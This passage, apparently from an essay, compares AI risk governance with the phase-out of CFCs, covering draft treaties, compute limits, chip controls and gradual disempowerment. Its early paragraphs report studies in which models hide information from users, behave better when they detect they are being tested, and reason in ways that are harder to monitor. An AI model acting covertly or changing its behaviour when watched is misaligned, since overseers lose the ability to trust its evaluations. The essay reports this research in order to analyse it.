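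This control is limited because a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Combining defences improves protection only if they fail for different reasons, just as a second antibiotic adds nothing when the same mutation makes bacteria resistant to both. Good behaviour today also may not continue. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

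The pessimists' best argument is that a model, unlike a virus, may learn to recognise a test. In September 2025 Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as hiding information from its user. In tests unlike its training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also wrote more often that it was probably being tested, and further experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions rarer. An unknown share of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the laboratory.

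Researchers can partly correct for models behaving better when they know they are being tested. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model, in which simple changes to the model's internal activity reduced its awareness of being tested. The model then misbehaved somewhat more, so ordinary tests had made it look slightly safer than it was.

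Measurement may get harder as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. People could measure the results of all the lasting fixes for diseases, pests and pollutants, and a working fix did not make the screwworm or the ozone layer harder to measure.

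Lindsey's team is developing tools that read a model's internal activity, for cases where its output is no longer reliable. If the tools work, developers could check a fix even on a model that can detect that it is being tested. Without them, it would be hard to distinguish a model that has stopped misbehaving from one that has become better at detecting when it is being observed.

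## Could AI risk be settled as CFCs were?

Even a reliable fix protects people only if all the leading developers use it. A treaty made the world's CFC producers switch to other chemicals, and some writers want a similar one for AI.

Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the campaign group Center for Humane Technology, suggests a "Montreal Protocol for AI" in *The Crisis That United Humanity*, a September 2025 episode of the podcast *Your Undivided Attention*. Governments would agree on standards for the companies in their countries and share what they know about the risks. Harris mainly wants to persuade people that a reckless AI race isn't inevitable. Baxter makes a more specific proposal in *The architecture of the threshold*, where a treaty would monitor computing power as the Montreal Protocol monitored CFC production.

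In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) is more cautious about the precedent and argues that the ozone treaty shows that regulating an entire industry worldwide isn't a crazy idea, but not that it would be easy. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people.

The main objection is that few plants made CFCs and substitutes were simple to adopt. One commenter, replying to a forum post by Dlal celebrating the treaty, called ozone depletion "an exceptionally easy problem to solve" for these reasons. Another answered that only a handful of companies make the leading AI models, so governments could pause them fairly easily too.

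### Few producers, many copies

The second commenter is right about the number of producers. Susan Solomon, the ozone scientist who was Harris's guest on the podcast, recalls that perhaps a dozen companies made CFCs. In late 2026 the strongest public AI models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the United States about seven months ahead of China, the next closest country.

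The chip industry is even more concentrated. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) explains that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Nvidia dominates the design of these chips. Scher estimates that about three factories make the essential part of all AI chips.

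*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that members of a treaty refuse to export large quantities of advanced chips to countries that don't accept international safeguards. This resembles the ozone treaty's ban on trading CFCs with non-members, which helped persuade every country to join.

An AI Frontiers article argues that such controls are unlikely to last. Smugglers have reportedly taken many Nvidia chips into China despite export controls, and Chinese companies may learn to make equally good ones. The article is responding to people who want to govern AI like nuclear weapons, but its objection applies to any treaty that relies on controlling chips.

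People can also go on copying the AI models a company has released after it stops training new ones, whereas a factory that stops making CFCs adds nothing more to the supply. The best downloadable models are Chinese and only months behind the leading ones, so a treaty signed today would leave very capable systems in circulation.

### A limit that weakens every year

Breaking the rules on a large scale would be hard to hide. Scher points out that one H100, a common AI chip, uses about as much electricity as a home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town. Small data centres are much harder to find.

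*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty based on this difference. The treaty would ban training that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller training runs unrestricted.

But researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard halves about every eight months. The table applies that rate to a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the last column assumes that training runs at 40 percent of that speed.

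| Years from now | Operations needed | H100 chips needed for a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10²³ | 120 |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10²² | 15 |
| 6 | 2 × 10²¹ | 2 |

During the fifth year the figure drops below 10²², so a developer could train the forbidden model without permission. A kilogram of CFC-12, by contrast, will destroy as much ozone six years from now as it does today. Governments could fix a limit on CFCs and leave it alone, but they would have to keep lowering a limit on computation to hold AI at its current level.

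The draft treaty would address this by banning research that makes training more efficient. The ban would probably slow the halving a great deal, since the estimate comes from years when researchers were free to experiment. But research releases nothing like CFC-11 that can be measured in the air, and Scher calls checking such a ban one of the plan's weak points.

### Can governments agree on the harm?

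Scientists could measure the ozone hole and test what caused it. They can measure some AI failures too, such as cheating on tasks, but the catastrophe a treaty is meant to prevent hasn't happened. Scher and colleagues rely on expert opinion instead. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at top AI conferences, 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues think even a 10 percent chance justifies a halt, but someone who puts the chance at one in a million would see only the halt's drawbacks.

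Solomon thinks people act on environmental problems that are personal, perceptible and practical to solve. Skin cancer made ozone loss personal, satellite images made it perceptible, and substitute chemicals made it practical to solve. She worries that AI is too new for most people to have anything to compare it with.

Governments agreed to limit CFCs before they were certain what caused the ozone hole, but after they had seen the hole. With AI, there might be no evidence that convinces everyone until the disaster happens.

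### What would AI companies sell instead?

People who bought refrigerators wanted cold food and didn't care which gas was in the pipes, so chemists could remove the chlorine that destroyed ozone and still sell a gas that did the job. Advanced AI is harder to replace because, as Scher says, AI systems become more dangerous as they become more powerful. Customers pay for their ability to carry out long and varied tasks without supervision, and that same ability worries people who fear losing control of AI systems.

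One possible substitute for general AI is narrow AI, which does a single kind of task. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes giving one international laboratory a monopoly on advanced general AI while letting narrow systems flourish. Its example of a narrow system is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A drug company might be happy with such a system, but a company that wants software to run its accounts, answer its customers and fix its website would need dozens of narrow systems and somebody to connect them.

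In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler argued that many limited AI services could together do everything a general agent could. Such services would meet most of the demand. But a customer who links enough of them and lets one direct the rest may end up with something very like the agent the services were supposed to replace.

Another possibility is AI that answers questions but doesn't act. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which would form theories to explain what it observes and estimate how likely an answer is to be true, without pursuing goals of its own. It could help researchers and check whether another system's planned action is dangerous. It might also give better advice than a current chatbot, because it wouldn't be trained to please users.

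An AI tool that only answers questions would not satisfy people who want the work done for them. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents will outcompete such tools because they save the time a person would spend reading each answer and acting on it. Turning a tool into an agent can also be easy, unlike turning HFC-134a back into CFC-12. A short program can prompt a model for the next step, carry it out, feed back the result and repeat.

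Hausenloy and colleagues admit that the safer designs they discuss can't compete with ordinary models trained on more computing power. HFC-134a couldn't compete with CFCs either until governments banned CFCs. A treaty banning those ordinary models could let safer designs succeed in the same way, as long as they were good enough for governments to keep the ban.

How good a substitute would have to be depends on what producers stand to lose, because larger losses give them more reason to lobby or cheat. Scher compares the CFC market of about $10 billion with Nvidia's share value of $4 trillion. Share value reflects profits expected over many years, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, and Scher's rough estimate is that the AI industry is about thirty times larger than the CFC market. If substitutes had provided 90 percent of the value of a $10 billion market, the loss would have been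 $1 billion a year. In a $300 billion market, a substitute would have to provide 99.7 percent of the value to keep the loss that small.

CFCs were also one product among many for DuPont, while AI is almost the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic. Solomon says CFC makers could see a chance to profit from something else, but AI companies are thinking about the enormous amounts of money they could make from what they already have. The public would also lose some of the hoped-for benefits of AI. *Notes from the other existential risk*, by a writer who has worked on climate change for years, points out that nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer, as some people claim AI will.

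The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) instead proposes Europe's carbon market as a model, where companies trade a limited number of permits to pollute. Emissions under that scheme have fallen by about 47 percent. Trading can make a limit cheaper to meet, as it did with lead in petrol, but companies still need a substitute. European power companies could cut emissions because they had gas, wind and solar power to switch to.

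The most realistic substitute for future AI may be the AI that already exists. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using current models, so nobody would have to give up a product they rely on. Companies and the public would lose future improvements, including any medical discoveries that depended on them. Finke expects governments to want a way out of such a limit. One condition for relaxing it might be the development of provably safe systems that deliver a significant fraction of the economic benefit of unrestricted ones, but no developer has such a system to sell.

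### The Manchester Compact

Current diplomacy is much less ambitious than a phase-out. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain hopes to agree during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should report risks and incidents, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

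None of these aims would take a product off the market or limit its production. The announcement followed a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute said there was no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems. Burnham therefore can't ask companies to switch to a safe method the way governments asked manufacturers to switch refrigerants.

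China issued interim measures on generative AI in 2023 and an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024, which it has since revised. *Notes from the other existential risk* counts the revised framework's concern for safety as early evidence that China is engaging constructively. The British and Chinese approaches are separate so far, but they could become the basis of an agreement if they turn out to be similar.

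The compact looks more like the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments agreed to study the ozone layer but did not commit to any cuts. The Montreal Protocol added cuts two years later. Some lawyers recommend a similar approach to AI, although *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* argues that a broad first treaty should already contain some specific obligations.

Finke gives a good reason not to copy Vienna exactly. Ozone loss was slow and roughly linear, while AI development is fast and exponential. At the rate in the table above, the computation needed to train a given model would fall to an eighth during two years of talks. Finke would therefore begin with restrictions and spend the next five years working out when to relax them.

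An early agreement can still be useful if it creates an organisation that is ready to act in a crisis. The Vienna Convention was signed two months before British scientists reported the ozone hole, so governments already had somewhere to negotiate. *Breaking the deadlock* (2026), a paper from the think tank Chatham House, finds that governments respond best to crises when they can use existing institutions and monitoring.

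Britain intends to seek this international agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). With ozone, the United States acted at home first by banning CFC spray cans, which gave American companies a reason to want the same rules for their foreign competitors.

### When AI does what its owners want

A safer replacement for dangerous AI could still put people out of work, which worries the public more than AI going rogue. *Notes from the other existential risk* cites an Anthropic survey in which 64 percent of people were concerned about job losses and 27 percent about rogue AI.

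*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that replacing people with AI could eventually lead to a catastrophe even if no AI system turns against its users. Economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well today partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, songs and ideas spread only if people pass them on, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does these jobs better and more cheaply, economies, cultures and governments can carry on without most people and have less reason to serve them.

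Each step toward relying on AI can be sensible. A company replaces its accountants with AI because its competitors have. A lonely person talks to an AI companion because it is kind and always available. A ministry uses AI to process claims because it makes fewer mistakes.

The losses also reinforce one another. People who lose their jobs could normally demand help from the government, but a government funded by AI companies depends less on those people's taxes. If AI also produces most of the news and entertainment, people may find it harder to notice what is happening or to organise against it. This is close to what Ellul meant by self-augmentation, a growth of technique that nobody chooses.

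Countries that depend on oil revenue are a partial test of this argument, because their governments can also raise money without taxing most of their citizens. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Ten years later Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries over a much longer period and found no general harmful effect on democracy. Norway remained democratic after it found oil, but it was already a stable democracy. Oil states still need people to work as police and soldiers, so they can't show what would happen if AI did those jobs too.

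One reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people would resist before it was too late. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and observes that they assume technical progress will continue without interruption while people lose power. That is a strong assumption, because mass unemployment could bring strikes, new taxes or a government elected to restrict AI, any of which could interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that strikes work only while employers need the strikers. Much therefore depends on whether people notice that they are losing influence while they still have enough to act.

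Another reply is that AI that really served its users would warn them and help them protect their interests. This could help a lot, but it wouldn't remove the competition. An honest adviser might tell a company's owner that replacing workers is bad for society and still have to admit that the company will go bankrupt if it keeps them.

People could also keep their influence without jobs. Pensioners don't work, yet they have incomes and political power. If everyone owned a share of the AI companies or received a payment from their profits, wages would matter less. This is probably the best reply, because many people have long had influence without working. But pensioners depend on laws that others enforce and taxes that others pay, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would keep such promises to people they no longer needed.

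No single product causes this harm, so phasing one out would not end it. Banning AI accountants would leave AI companions and AI officials in use, and each of these does some good. Limiting training would slow the process but not stop it, because companies could keep finding new uses for existing models. Narrow and non-agentic systems could also replace many workers.

A purely technical fix is therefore unlikely to be enough. Weinberg's fixes left people's behaviour much as it was, whereas this harm is a change in what people do and who needs them. There is also no agreed measure of success, because people disagree about how much power citizens, companies and governments should have. With measles, everyone could see that vaccinated children didn't catch it. Kulveit and colleagues call for regulation, international coordination and major changes to society, and for research into how such changes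 could work. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly concludes that much of the work would have to happen outside the AI systems, by managing how society adopts them and making sure people's needs are met.

Technology could still help, for example by tracking how many important decisions people still make. Early warning would be especially valuable. Solomon says we should always ask how hard a mistake would be to undo, and a loss of influence would be very hard to undo because people would need influence to regain it.
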